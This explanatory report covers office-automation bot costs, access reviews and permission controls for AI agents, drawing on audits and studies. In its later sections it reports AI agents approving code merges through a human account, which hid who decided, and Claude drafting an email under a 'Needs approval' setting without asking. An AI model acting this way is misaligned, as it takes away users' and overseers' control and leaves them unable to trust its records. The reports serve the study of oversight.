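| Reassigning employees' roles in an IT system | 316 | 316 | In use |
| Security awareness training | 250 | 0 | Abandoned |
| Reminders about overdue training | 100 | 100 | Finished, never used |
| Grant announcement letters | 80 | 0 | Abandoned |
| Five small bots, which users counted as three | 198 | 198 | In use |

The first two bots account for 11,200 of the claimed hours, and nobody was using either. The obligations bot took about three years to develop, and by then employees had processed the transactions by hand. In the break-even formula, n had fallen to zero before the bot was ready. HUD cut back the survey bot during development but continued to claim the original 2,100 hours. The billing office had estimated 500 hours for its three bots together, but the technology office counted 500 for each.

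The inspectors' total is also an estimate, because it relies on users' reports rather than timed work. But the largest part of the gap came from bots that were not running, so timing the work would not close it. One of the seven bots in use reportedly gave inaccurate results, and its users were considering doing the work by hand again.

HUD did not track what each bot cost. The inspectors could find contractor costs for only a few, and those figures excluded HUD's own staff, software licenses and computing. HUD spent at least $489,885 on the bot that sends training reminders, a job the inspectors thought ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could have done. The bot for grant letters cost at least $104,811 before its users decided it was no better than the mail-merge function they already had. The role-reassignment bot cost at least $408,238. HUD OIG calculated that this would come to about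 $250 for each hour saved if HUD used the bot for five years, not including upkeep.

Users also lost time. One finished bot was impractical because the employee running it could not use the assigned virtual machine for anything else until the bot finished. Differences between the computers used for testing and those used for daily work caused other failures.

HUD could do little to repair its bots. Two employees managed the program alongside other duties, and neither they nor their colleagues had much training in the technology. When HUD stopped funding its main bot contract in March 2022, it had no staff who could properly maintain the bots if they stopped working. It had also failed to store the central activity logs, and its technology office was unaware that at least two of the bots it reported as in use did not work.

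### Savings without records

HUD OIG cited the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, as an example of what a good program could achieve. GSA had reportedly built more than 100 bots and saved 430,000 hours, although HUD OIG noted that it had not checked these figures. Nine months later, GSA's own inspector general concluded that the agency lacked evidence for the savings it claimed.

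GSA said in its 2020 financial report that over 70 bots let it "reclaim more than 240,000 work hours every year". Its program manager gave a similar figure in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*: 75 automations freed an average of about 3,400 hours each. GSA's target was 2,000 hours per bot, roughly one employee's working year, so by that figure the average bot did the work of 1.7 people. A bot could save that much time on a high-volume task, but HUD's seven working bots averaged 145 hours.

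The inspectors recommended that GSA develop objective measures of hours saved that an auditor could check, and track the cost of developing each bot. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after reviewing documents and doing limited testing of the new procedures, the inspectors decided that GSA had taken appropriate action and needed to do nothing further. They did not publish a new figure for the hours saved, so the original claim may be roughly right or far too high. MeriTalk reported that a separate audit in 2024 found the program had not followed its own security requirements for bots.

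In May 2019, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) introduced a bot that checks several websites to see whether a company is eligible for a government contract and able to do the work. The IRS estimated that each use would save 2.5 hours, or 11,250 hours a year. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) compared the bot's usage records with new contracts and could match its use to only 1,096 of them. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) therefore estimates that the bot saved 2,740 hours in its first year.

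The original estimate requires 4,500 checks a year, but the inspectors counted only 2,774 new contracts over about 13 months. Using the bot for all of them would have saved fewer than 7,000 hours. Many of the 224 contracting staff continued to do the checks by hand, even though the IRS had offered them all training. Managers did not require them to use the bot because they feared that doing so would hurt morale. The figure of 2.5 hours saved per use also came from the IRS, and TIGTA did not test whether the bot's checks were as accurate as manual ones.

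The IRS paid the contractor $376,450 to help develop the bot, but the money came from its general technology budget, so the bot program's accounts did not include it. The IRS also did not assign any other costs to the bot, such as employees' time. The program spent $5.1 million in the 2019 fiscal year, but the IRS generally could not say how much of that was spent on each bot.

The inspectors valued an hour of a senior contracting officer's time at $120. At that rate, the contractor costs alone would take the following times to recover:

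| Bot | Contractor cost | Hours saved per year | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS: contractor checks | $376,450 | 2,740 | 1.1 |
| HUD: role reassignment | $408,238 | 316 | 10.8 |
| HUD: grant letters | $104,811 | 80 (expected) | 10.9 |
| HUD: training reminders | $489,885 | 100 (expected) | 40.8 |

Even at a quarter of its expected use, the IRS bot would recover its contractor cost in about 14 months. It replaced 2.5 hours of work per use, and staff used it on more than a thousand contracts. HUD spent similar amounts on bots for tasks that took its employees only 100 to 300 hours a year, so those bots could hardly have paid for themselves even if they had worked perfectly without repair.

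A person using an agent could make HUD's mistake by remembering how much time they expected to save and never checking whether they saved it. To avoid this, they would need to record how long the task takes by hand before delegating it, then track the time spent on corrections and new rules.

### What satisfied companies report

Deloitte's surveys were much more favorable to bots. In 2017, organizations that used bots regularly reported recovering their investment in 11.5 months on average, while those still running pilots expected to do so in 9.3 months. About 90% reported that bots had met or exceeded their expectations for compliance and accuracy, 86% for productivity and 61% for cost reduction. However, 63% said that set-up had taken longer than expected.

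More than 400 people answered the survey, but the satisfaction results come from only 32 respondents, whose organizations had gone beyond a pilot. This excludes any organization that gave up after a pilot, as the hospital did. The respondents also reported their own savings, and HUD's technology office would presumably have reported excellent results too. Deloitte sells the services that the survey covers.

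In 2017, only 3% of the companies ran more than 50 bots, which surprised Deloitte because companies reported low costs and high benefits. According to ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies*, the share with more than 50 automations was 4% in 2018 and 8% in 2019. In Deloitte's 2020 survey, it was 13%. A later survey of 479 executives, described in *Companies turn to automation to enable remote working*, also found that 13% used automation at scale.

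The number of bots is an imperfect measure of success. In 2017, Deloitte described one bank where about 150 bots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed around 500 bots for the same work because it had planned them less carefully. The second bank looks more advanced by this measure, but it has more than three times as many bots to maintain.

The estimated average payback time also rose, from 16 months in the previous survey to 22 in Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence*, which attributes the increase to larger investments. Companies were adding AI and other tools by then, so the comparison with 2017 is loose. Companies may also have automated the easiest tasks first, which would help explain the increase. The invoice company expected trouble with about half of its remaining processes.

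### Keeping repairs down

Some organizations have found ways to reduce the upkeep. Case studies at two Dutch banks, including Rabobank, and at the postal company PostNL and the city of Rotterdam contributed to eleven guidelines for keeping bots maintainable. Experts, mostly academics, then helped refine the list. The guidelines assume that departments build their own bots with support from a central team.

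Before anyone writes a script, the company should choose a vendor that suits its staff's abilities as well as its budget, explain the plans to its IT department, and ask software architects whether a bot is the right solution. Sometimes a permanent connection between the applications is better, with a bot filling in until it is ready. HUD might have avoided its expensive reminder bot by asking such a question.

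Departments should build bots to common standards and reuse parts from a shared library. If 20 bots use the same module to log in to an accounting system, a change to the login screen requires one repair instead of 20. The central team can train departments or lend them an expert, check their work as they build, and review each bot before it goes into use. Rabobank assigns a coordinator to follow a department's progress.

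The guidelines also recommend asking software suppliers to announce changes. The second bank arranged for two months' notice, but often could not get this for external websites. The hospital would have had the same difficulty with insurers' sites. A company can also encourage customers and suppliers to send information in a standard format, so that the bot has fewer exceptions to handle. Finally, the guidelines recommend that employees whose work changes have a plan for new skills or a different role.

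All this may be worthwhile for a bank with many bots, but one person with an agent cannot maintain a review team or negotiate with an airline about its website. The agent's provider could do some of this work for all its users, for example by testing the agent whenever a popular service changes.

### A bot and an AI agent do the same job

An AI agent can read a page and decide where to click, so it should need fewer repairs than a bot. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, compared the two on a task that a Brazilian breast specialist had been doing by hand: logging in to a laboratory's website, finding each patient and downloading the mammography and breast ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025. The site also listed similarly named letters, used to locate a lesion before surgery, which the doctor did not want.

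The bot was a script with a fixed sequence of actions. The agent received written instructions and chose its own clicks. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. Each program processed the same 69 patients twice, seven days apart. The results below combine both rounds, except in the last two rows.

| | Bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
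| Wanted reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Running cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Wanted reports found in the first round | 100% | 92.96% |
| Wanted reports found in the second round | 100% | 100% |

The bot was faster, cheaper and more accurate overall. The agent missed all five reports in the first round, but both programs found every wanted report in the second, with the same patients and instructions. Schulz and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also report that both programs downloaded every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the five misses.

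The bot made mistakes even though the website's layout stayed the same. It sometimes saved the wrong part of a page because its script chose the largest frame, or tried to read a frame that was still loading. The researchers corrected the script, and these errors did not appear in later tests.

The difference in speed would matter little to most users. The agent took about four hours to process all 69 patients, compared with less than 20 minutes for the bot, but nobody had to wait. The bot is also only about 16 cents cheaper to run per report. If a developer charges $100 an hour to repair it, one hour of repairs uses up the savings on 637 reports. A clinic that downloads 71 reports a week would save about $580 a year with the bot, enough to pay for just under six hours of repairs.

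The agent's mistakes could easily outweigh those savings. A missing report may delay a patient's treatment, and finding it means checking the agent's downloads against the website. If the doctor spends one extra minute per patient on this, checking for 69 patients takes more than an hour. That hour is probably worth more than the $11 the bot saves in running costs each round. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes but could also cost more to run.

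### From writing steps to writing limits

The experiment could not test the agent's main expected advantage, adapting to website changes, because the website did not change. If the laboratory moved its search box, someone would probably have to repair the bot, while a capable agent would look for the box and continue. Such an agent could have eliminated much of the upkeep at the hospital, whose insurers kept changing their websites.

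An agent would still need other upkeep. In the experiment, the agent and the bot used the same fixed code to select reports by date and keyword, so when the doctor wants reports from 2026, someone has to change the dates for both. At the invoice company, the two people monitoring the bot fixed faults, added new invoice formats and inspected the results. An agent could take over many of the repairs and perhaps handle most new formats, but someone would still have to inspect the results because tens of thousands of dollars are at stake on each invoice.

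Unlike the bot, the agent also needed prompt instructions to process each report exactly once and never to return to the login page or repeat a search for a patient, because agents that choose their own actions can get stuck in loops. It had to call a fixed piece of code to extract a report instead of trying to do so itself. Some of these rules deal with how a particular model or its software behaves, which adds a kind of upkeep that bots do not have, because a new version might make the rules unnecessary or require different ones.

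A bot can only perform the actions in its script. Both programs logged in with the doctor's own password, but nobody had to forbid the bot from changing a patient's details or sending a message. An agent with the same password might try anything the website allows, unless an instruction or a technical barrier prevents it. The user doesn't have to list every click for the agent, but does have to think about which actions they don't want it to take.

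Such limits should need revision less often than a script. A rule against sharing patients' reports with anyone else still applies after the laboratory redesigns its website, whereas the redesign can break dozens of scripted steps. But a developer usually learns of a missing step quickly, because it stops the bot the first time it runs, while a missing limit may cause no trouble for months, until the agent meets a situation in which it matters.

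AI can help more with writing down the steps of a task than with setting the limits. In 2024, Wornow and colleagues gave GPT-4 screenshots and a log of clicks from recordings of people doing 30 web tasks, and asked it to write instructions for each. A person could have completed 93% of the tasks by following those instructions, compared with 60% when GPT-4 had only a short description of the task. Today's models would presumably do better, which could eliminate most of the time spent on mapping. But a recording of an employee paying an invoice gives little indication of which invoices they would have refused to pay.

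## Access reviews: checking who may do what

Companies have long had to limit what their employees can do in computer systems, and many have to recheck those limits on a schedule. An access right, or permission, lets an account do one thing, such as open a customer's file or approve a payment. A manager usually requests the right and an administrator enters it. The software then allows the action automatically until somebody removes the right.

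Security specialists recommend least privilege, giving people only the access their jobs need. But people change jobs, and it is easy to forget to remove their old access. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an employee at the French bank Société Générale who moved from monitoring trades to making them. He kept access from his old job and used it to trade far beyond the bank's limits. In 2008 the bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion.

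People rarely complain about having access rights they don't need, so companies hold access reviews, in which managers or the people responsible for a system confirm or revoke each right on a list.

Regulation is a major reason for these reviews. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers financial reporting by US public companies; HIPAA, the US law on health information; Basel III, a set of international banking standards; and MaRisk, Germany's risk-management rules for banks. A paper in Kern's dissertation on identity and access management, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), adds the EU's data protection regulation and the security standard ISO 27002. One review a year is usually enough, but some companies hold one every quarter because they fear that too few managers will take part in any single review.

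### What a review costs

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with 30 rights each and reviews every right four times a year. Its managers make 120,000 decisions a year. At 10 seconds each, that takes about 333 hours. At 60 seconds, it takes 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

| Time per decision | Hours per year | Cost per year at $100 an hour | Time per review for a manager with 10 staff |
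|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 333 | $33,300 | 50 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | $200,000 | 5 hours |

Ten seconds is enough to read an employee's name and the title of a right, but probably not to find out what an unfamiliar right allows or to ask them about it. To review access properly, a manager has to set aside most of a working day every quarter, on top of their regular work.

The lower figure is closer to what people do. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students, most of them studying business informatics or IT security, to review 160 rights in a fictional marketing department. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about 8 seconds per right.

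### How well reviewers decide

The students had a one-page description of the department's three teams and their tasks, which contained everything they needed to decide correctly. Half of the 160 rights were unnecessary. The students revoked about 61 of these 80, missing roughly a quarter, and also revoked about 9 of the 80 rights that employees needed.

Students who took longer did not generally make better decisions, although the six who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than the rest. One student accepted everything and another rejected everything, each keeping the answer the software had already selected.

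In the experiment, one group saw "accept" preselected for every right, another saw "reject" preselected, and a third had to choose each time. The first two groups finished in 19 and 21 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the third. The "reject" group revoked more rights, 77 instead of 68, but employees needed some of the extra ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Real reviewers appear to revoke far less. Ten specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that on average 22.8% of the rights in medium-sized and large organizations are unnecessary. But the paper also cites an earlier case study of a real company, where reviewers revoked only 1.2% of all rights. If both figures applied to the example company, 6,840 of its 30,000 rights would be unnecessary, and a review would remove 360. Even if every revocation were correct, about 95% of the unnecessary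 rights would remain.

The 22.8% is an estimate by specialists who make their living from managing access, and the company in the case study may have had fewer unnecessary rights than most. Two of the paper's authors also work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment. Even so, 1.2% would be correct only if the company had unusually few unnecessary rights.

Managers have good reason to leave rights alone. If they revoke one that an employee needs, work stops and everyone knows who caused it. Keeping an unnecessary one probably causes no trouble, and if it does, they share the blame with everyone who approved it before. Forcing them to think harder may not help. One of the specialists recalled requiring reviewers to write a note about each right, until one reviewer entered question marks in every box.

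Better software helps more with speed than with accuracy. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people about access reviews and concluded that reviewers need to know the employee's job and the history of the rights as well as the rights themselves. They designed an interface to show this information and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. Their interface made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

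Some reviewers leave most of the lists they receive unchecked. Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators at two universities and three non-profit organizations, most of whom managed doors and keys rather than files. One administrator sent out a monthly list of who could enter which rooms. Two of the recipients, whom the researchers also interviewed, checked it only once or twice a year, and occasionally found someone who should not have had access.

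### Getting more from each decision

At 10 seconds a decision, the example company spends 83 hours on one review and removes 360 rights, or about 14 minutes and $23 per right removed. That is worth spending to remove a right that lets a trader conceal losses, but not one that only opens the cafeteria menu. Baumer and colleagues suggest first sorting the rights into meaningful groups, so that the software can preselect "accept" for harmless ones and draw attention to critical ones.

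They also suggest reviewing only rights that are new or have changed. If 5% of rights change in a quarter, managers at the example company have 1,500 decisions to make. They could spend a minute on each and finish in 25 hours, less than a third of the time it takes to rush through the whole list. But the company would also have to review the rights of anyone who has changed jobs, because a right can become unnecessary without changing, as the one at Société Générale did.

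Other rights need no review if they expire when they should. At one of the universities that Bauer and colleagues studied, the card system used the registrar's records, so people automatically lost access to shared buildings when they left. The administrator who sent out the monthly lists gave temporary staff an end date when he first entered them. This worked well, although occasionally a manager forgot to report a change of plan and someone could not get in. Six of the administrators said nobody had told them about staff changes that should have affected access.

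### Roles

A company can also write fewer rules by using role-based access. An administrator defines a role such as "bank teller", gives it the rights a teller needs, and assigns it to every teller. If tellers need a new application, the administrator changes one role instead of hundreds of accounts. When a teller becomes a loan officer, the administrator replaces the old role with the new one, which also removes the old rights.

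*Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) used interviews and a survey of companies that together employed 2 million people to estimate the costs and benefits of assigning permissions by role. For organizations with more than 500 employees, introducing roles typically took 18 months and cost an average of $241 per employee, mostly for the time managers and IT staff spent working out which roles to create and who should have them.

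The savings came to $143 per employee per year. Only $2 of this came from the work of granting rights, where the managers interviewed had often expected to save the most. Another $30 came from new or transferred employees waiting less time for the access they needed. The remaining $111 came from easier maintenance and certification of the access rules, including reviews and audits.

At those rates, a company recovers the set-up cost about 20 months after the roles are in place, or a little over three years after starting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had developed the basic model of role-based access, commissioned the analysis to measure the value of its own work. The savings also rely on companies' estimates of their own time, and such estimates proved unreliable for office bots. Even if the savings were half as large, though, the company would still recover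 its costs within five years of starting.

Reviews also take less time. Suppose the 1,000 employees have three roles each and the company has 100 roles with 30 rights each. Managers check 3,000 assignments of roles to people, and specialists check 3,000 assignments of rights to roles. Four reviews a year at 60 seconds per decision take 400 hours instead of 2,000. But each decision matters more, because one unnecessary right in a role goes to everyone who has that role.

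### Why roles multiply

Few people do exactly the same job. If one teller also handles foreign currency, the administrator can add foreign-currency access to the teller role, which breaks least privilege by giving it to every teller, or create a second role for that one person, which adds upkeep. Over the years, new applications, reorganizations and special projects create many such choices.

Kern gives figures from real companies. A pharmaceutical technology manufacturer had 13,801 roles for 35,559 people, or one role for every 2.6 people. A financial company had 2,385 roles for 7,344 users, or one for every 3.1. If the example company had one role for every three employees, with the same 30 rights in each role, its reviews would take about 866 hours a year instead of 400.

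Cleaning up afterwards is possible but slow. Kern and colleagues simulated two rounds of simplification at the financial company, with a program standing in for the company's experts and rejecting a fifth of the proposed changes. The two rounds removed 22% of the redundant assignments and reduced a measure of the rules' complexity by about 10%.

Administrators in the study by Bauer and colleagues disliked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. One administrator gave each project group a shared folder, but then two members of a group wanted to hide something from the others. He was willing to make them a separate folder once, but not five times. O'Connor and Loomis likewise concluded that for some users and rights, defining and maintaining a role will always cost too much.

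Another way to write fewer rules is to label actions by their purpose. Laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act require companies to separate certain duties, so the person who grants a loan, for example, cannot also approve it. One financial company sorted its sensitive rights and roles into 14 classes and listed 32 pairs of classes that nobody may combine. This took 529 entries, including the labels, while writing the same prohibitions as pairs of roles would have taken 12,295. The user of an AI agent could similarly label some actions as reading private data and others as contacting strangers, then forbid the agent from doing both in one task.

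### Deriving rights from logs

Since people find it hard to say which rights a job needs, software can try to work it out from records. The simplest method uses activity logs to list every right an account used in, say, the past 90 days, and proposes removing the others. To create roles, the software groups people who use similar rights and makes a role from the rights they share. Someone still has to approve the result, but they start from a short list instead of having to write one from scratch.

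But a log records what people did, which may differ from what they should be able to do. For example, an accountant might have 30 rights and have used 12 of them in the past 90 days. One of the 12 opens colleagues' salary files, which the accountant should not read but sometimes looks at out of curiosity. One of the 18 unused rights is for closing the annual accounts, which the accountant needs every January. The program would keep the right to open salary files and remove the right to close the accounts.

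A longer record would include the January task, but it would also preserve more old mistakes and rights from previous jobs. Even a very long record can't include a legitimate need that has not yet come up, such as restoring data after a fire. And if several accountants read the salary files, a program looking for common patterns would give the next accountant hired the right to read them too.

Kern and colleagues used a different kind of record, the log of changes to people's jobs and rights. They argue that an employee's rights are most likely to be correct just after they join, before unnecessary ones have built up. Changes soon after a transfer are also informative. If nearly everyone who joins a department receives a certain role within days, the role probably belongs to the job.

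At the pharmaceutical manufacturer, their program found such patterns and turned them into rules. Using 20 of the most reliable rules, it identified 1,157 cases in which a person had a role that was unlikely for someone in their position. The company's experts examined some of these cases and agreed that they included roles people probably didn't need. They could not say how many of the 1,157 were unnecessary, because people still had to judge each case, and checking them all would have taken too much work.

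The same research suggests that a revoked right is better evidence than a confirmed one, because reviewers in doubt tend to confirm. Past approvals may therefore be unreliable data for training an AI agent. At the company where reviewers revoked 1.2% of rights, a model that approved everything would have agreed with them 98.8% of the time.

### The General Services Administration's bots

Programs need access rights, as employees do. The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US agency whose inspectors could not confirm its claims about hours saved. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. Many worked with sensitive data, including social security numbers. The agency's security policy set out how to supervise the bots, and *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), by the GSA Office of Inspector General, describes what happened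 to those requirements.

The policy required three kinds of monitoring:

- Software was supposed to raise an alert if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorized to. The bot program never developed the ability to do this.
- The employees who ran the bots, called custodians, were supposed to review the activity logs every week. They never received access to the logs.
- The program was supposed to review each bot's security and activities once a year before approving it for continued use. It did not complete these reviews.

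Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a new version of the policy that omitted all three requirements.

GSA also required the security plan for each computer system to list the bots that used it and describe what data they moved. The auditors picked 20 active bots and examined the plans for the 16 systems those bots used. None met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots. Ten did not list and authorize the special accounts that GSA uses to run bots. When GSA learned of this, it changed the requirement to "suggested actions". The auditors chose the bots by judgment, so the results may not apply to all 21 of the major systems that bots used, but the failure of all 16 plans leaves little doubt that noncompliance was common.

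The third problem was that people kept their access after a bot retired. Its custodians and developers no longer needed access to it or to the systems behind it, and GSA's access policy set a 14-day limit for dealing with such accounts. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, and GSA missed the limit for 55 of them. Seven custodians of one bot that handled Social Security numbers kept their access for almost ten months. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors asked, and GSA then removed it promptly. The program's director said GSA had never removed access for any of the 13 developers.

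The director explained that when setting up the program, nobody had thought about how to retire bots. Staff had requested removals informally, and for three custodians they could not produce a record that the removal had taken place. In June 2023 GSA introduced a procedure with a 30-day limit, but the limit conflicted with the 14-day policy and the procedure did not cover developers.

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, which included reassessing the policy, enforcing it and creating a proper process for ending access. It did not fully agree with the finding. The auditors had warned that a faulty bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, and GSA replied that its controls made this "technically impossible". It said that its policy changes kept the bots secure, that the 14-day rule only required staff to notify account managers, not to finish removing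 access, and that disabling retired bots reduced the risk from leftover access. It acknowledged that its removal practices needed improvement and promised to restore the requirement for security plans.

FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program* quotes another part of the reply, in which the agency said that no federal guidance existed for a bot program of this size, so it had been revising its security rules as it went along. The agency also reported no security incidents involving bots. The auditors answered that the deletion example was a general risk described in a guide from GSA's own community of bot users, and that the agency had dropped requirements as they pointed out each failure to comply.

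The absence of incidents is somewhat reassuring, but GSA had not built the monitoring that would have alerted it to a bot taking too much data. The agency could have calculated whether the requirements were unrealistic. If a weekly log review takes 15 minutes, it uses 13 hours per bot per year. That is about 9% of the 145 hours saved by the average working bot at the US housing department, and GSA claimed to save far more per bot. The reviews would have taken more time than the bots saved only if the bots saved very little or the logs took hours to read.

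### AI agents behind human accounts

A reviewer can read a bot's script to see which rights it needs, but an AI agent has no script, and it often works through a person's account, with all of that person's rights. *Who Approved This?*, an October 2026 study of a financial technology startup, shows how this can defeat a review. The company required approval and automated checks before anyone merged new code into the main version of its software. Every merge met this requirement while the company enforced it, but the study found that for 71 of them, an AI agent had submitted the approval through a human account.

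The records listed the account and the code version. Transcripts of the agents' work showed which approvals came from agents, but neither source showed who had decided to approve the code. A person may have read the code and told the agent to approve it, or may not have looked at it. Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using the human account. The company plans to give them their own identities before an auditor tests its controls for SOC 2, a standard for companies that handle customers' data.

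Separate identities would make the agents' actions easier to trace, but would also add accounts to review. Woollaston (2026) reports in *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* that non-human identities in organizations outnumber people by more than 80 to 1. The figure comes from a 2025 press release and covers far more than AI agents, since ordinary programs also need accounts. If the company with 1,000 employees had 80,000 such accounts with one right each, reviewing them every quarter at 10 seconds a decision would take 889 hours a year, well over twice as long as reviewing the employees.

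Someone with a personalized agent has a much smaller list. Ten connected services with five permissions each require 50 decisions, which take about 8 minutes at 10 seconds per decision. At a minute per decision, four reviews a year take 200 minutes, more than the 180 minutes of yearly upkeep assumed for the expense-report agent. The user has one advantage over a manager, which is knowing what they want the agent to do, but they are no more likely to notice a permission left over from a finished task, such as access to a bank account that the agent needed for last year's taxes. Setting an end date when granting the permission would take a few seconds, and the permission would then expire without a review.

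## An experiment with permission rules written by ordinary users

Many agents let their users choose standing rules from a short list. Anthropic explains that a company using Claude can also set rules for all its employees, such as letting Claude search email but not send it, and the employees cannot override them. A preview of Windows 11 offers "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow" for each agent's access to six personal folders, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025). Choosing one of three options takes seconds, but the rules are useful only if they stop actions the user doesn't want or reduce the number of approval prompts.

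### What users can specify today

Michael and Roesner surveyed such systems in the spring of 2026. Most of the 21 proposals came from academics. The five products were the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They classified each system by how the user specifies a rule, how the software derives its own internal rule from it, and how the software enforces that internal rule.

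In five of the proposals, users can't state rules, and a model predicts them from the user's request or other context. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five offer a fixed list of choices such as "always", "once" and "never". One proposal does both and is counted in both groups. Three label data as private or public, two let users write structured rules, and one accepts any rule the user can program.

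The software may apply the user's rule as written, convert it by a fixed procedure, or have a model interpret it. A rule like "don't send my address to strangers" is quick to write, but its effect depends on who the model classifies as a stranger. A rule that lists permitted recipients leaves less to interpretation but takes longer to write.

Twelve of the proposals enforce rules through ordinary code or the user's own decisions, so the same rule always has the same effect. Others use a second model to judge each action, and that model may judge the same action differently on another day. Twelve proposals reduce the work of writing rules and eleven give the rules a mathematically precise form, but none does both and also enforces the rules predictably.

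Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Another two update their rules from the user's answers to prompts but have no way to undo an update.

The products were better in this respect, but they tended to either prompt users often or decide without them. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode had no such settings and opened Gmail freely in the remote browser. Codex had an optional model that reviewed actions for users, but they could only switch it on or off for all tools at once.

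The product did not always request approval, even when the rule was "ask". Claude's version of this setting is "Needs approval", and with it on, Claude created an email draft without a prompt. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. Only blocking the tool entirely prevented it. In Claude Cowork, a user who had let the agent delete files in a folder could not withdraw that permission from the session, even by returning to it later.

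### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan tested whether rules of this kind protect people who don't work with software. Yan preregistered the experiment, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults from outside the software industry through an online testing service and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes' work. The analysis includes 113 of them.

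Each participant supervised a simulated assistant for one day. It handled email and the calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride, and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

Yan compared three ways to control the assistant:

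- Thirty-four people approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four people had help from an automated reviewer. Before the study, a Claude model had judged whether each action fitted the task. It let eight actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- Thirty-five people first wrote four standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, belonged to none of these categories and ran automatically.

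| Average per person | Approve every action | Automated review | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in one simulated day. Their share was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

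The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they may not have saved time, because the 13-second difference could easily be due to chance. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions, so the first group did not get its better protection simply by refusing everything.

Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. Those with rules reported about the same feeling of control, effort and understanding as the others. Users who feel in control may see no reason to revise a rule that isn't working.

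### Why "ask" postpones the decision

The 35 rule writers set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of them chose "ask" for all four categories.

With an "allow" or "never" rule, the user decides about an action before it comes up. With an "ask" rule, the user spends time on the rule and still has to decide at every prompt. An "ask" rule can keep the agent from acting on its own, but it adds nothing if the agent would have asked anyway. In the break-even formula, W goes up and a stays the same.

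Most of the failures came at the prompts. In the rule-writing group, 148 of 245 overreach actions went ahead. Only 15 of these ran under "allow" rules, and participants approved the other 133 themselves. These are the shares of prompts that each group approved:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Automated review | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
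| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan counted these actions as overreach even if the participant was glad to have them done. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which many travelers would probably appreciate. But leaving out that call hardly changes the comparison. The rule writers approved 61% of the prompts for the other six actions, compared with 32% in the group that approved everything.

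Part of this gap could come from who saw the prompts. Cautious people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to less cautious people. Counting everyone in each group removes this problem. By that count, the assistant read bank transactions or private messages in 51% of cases in the rule-writing group and 35% in the group that approved everything. The rule writers were more permissive overall, even counting the ten people whose rules blocked both actions.

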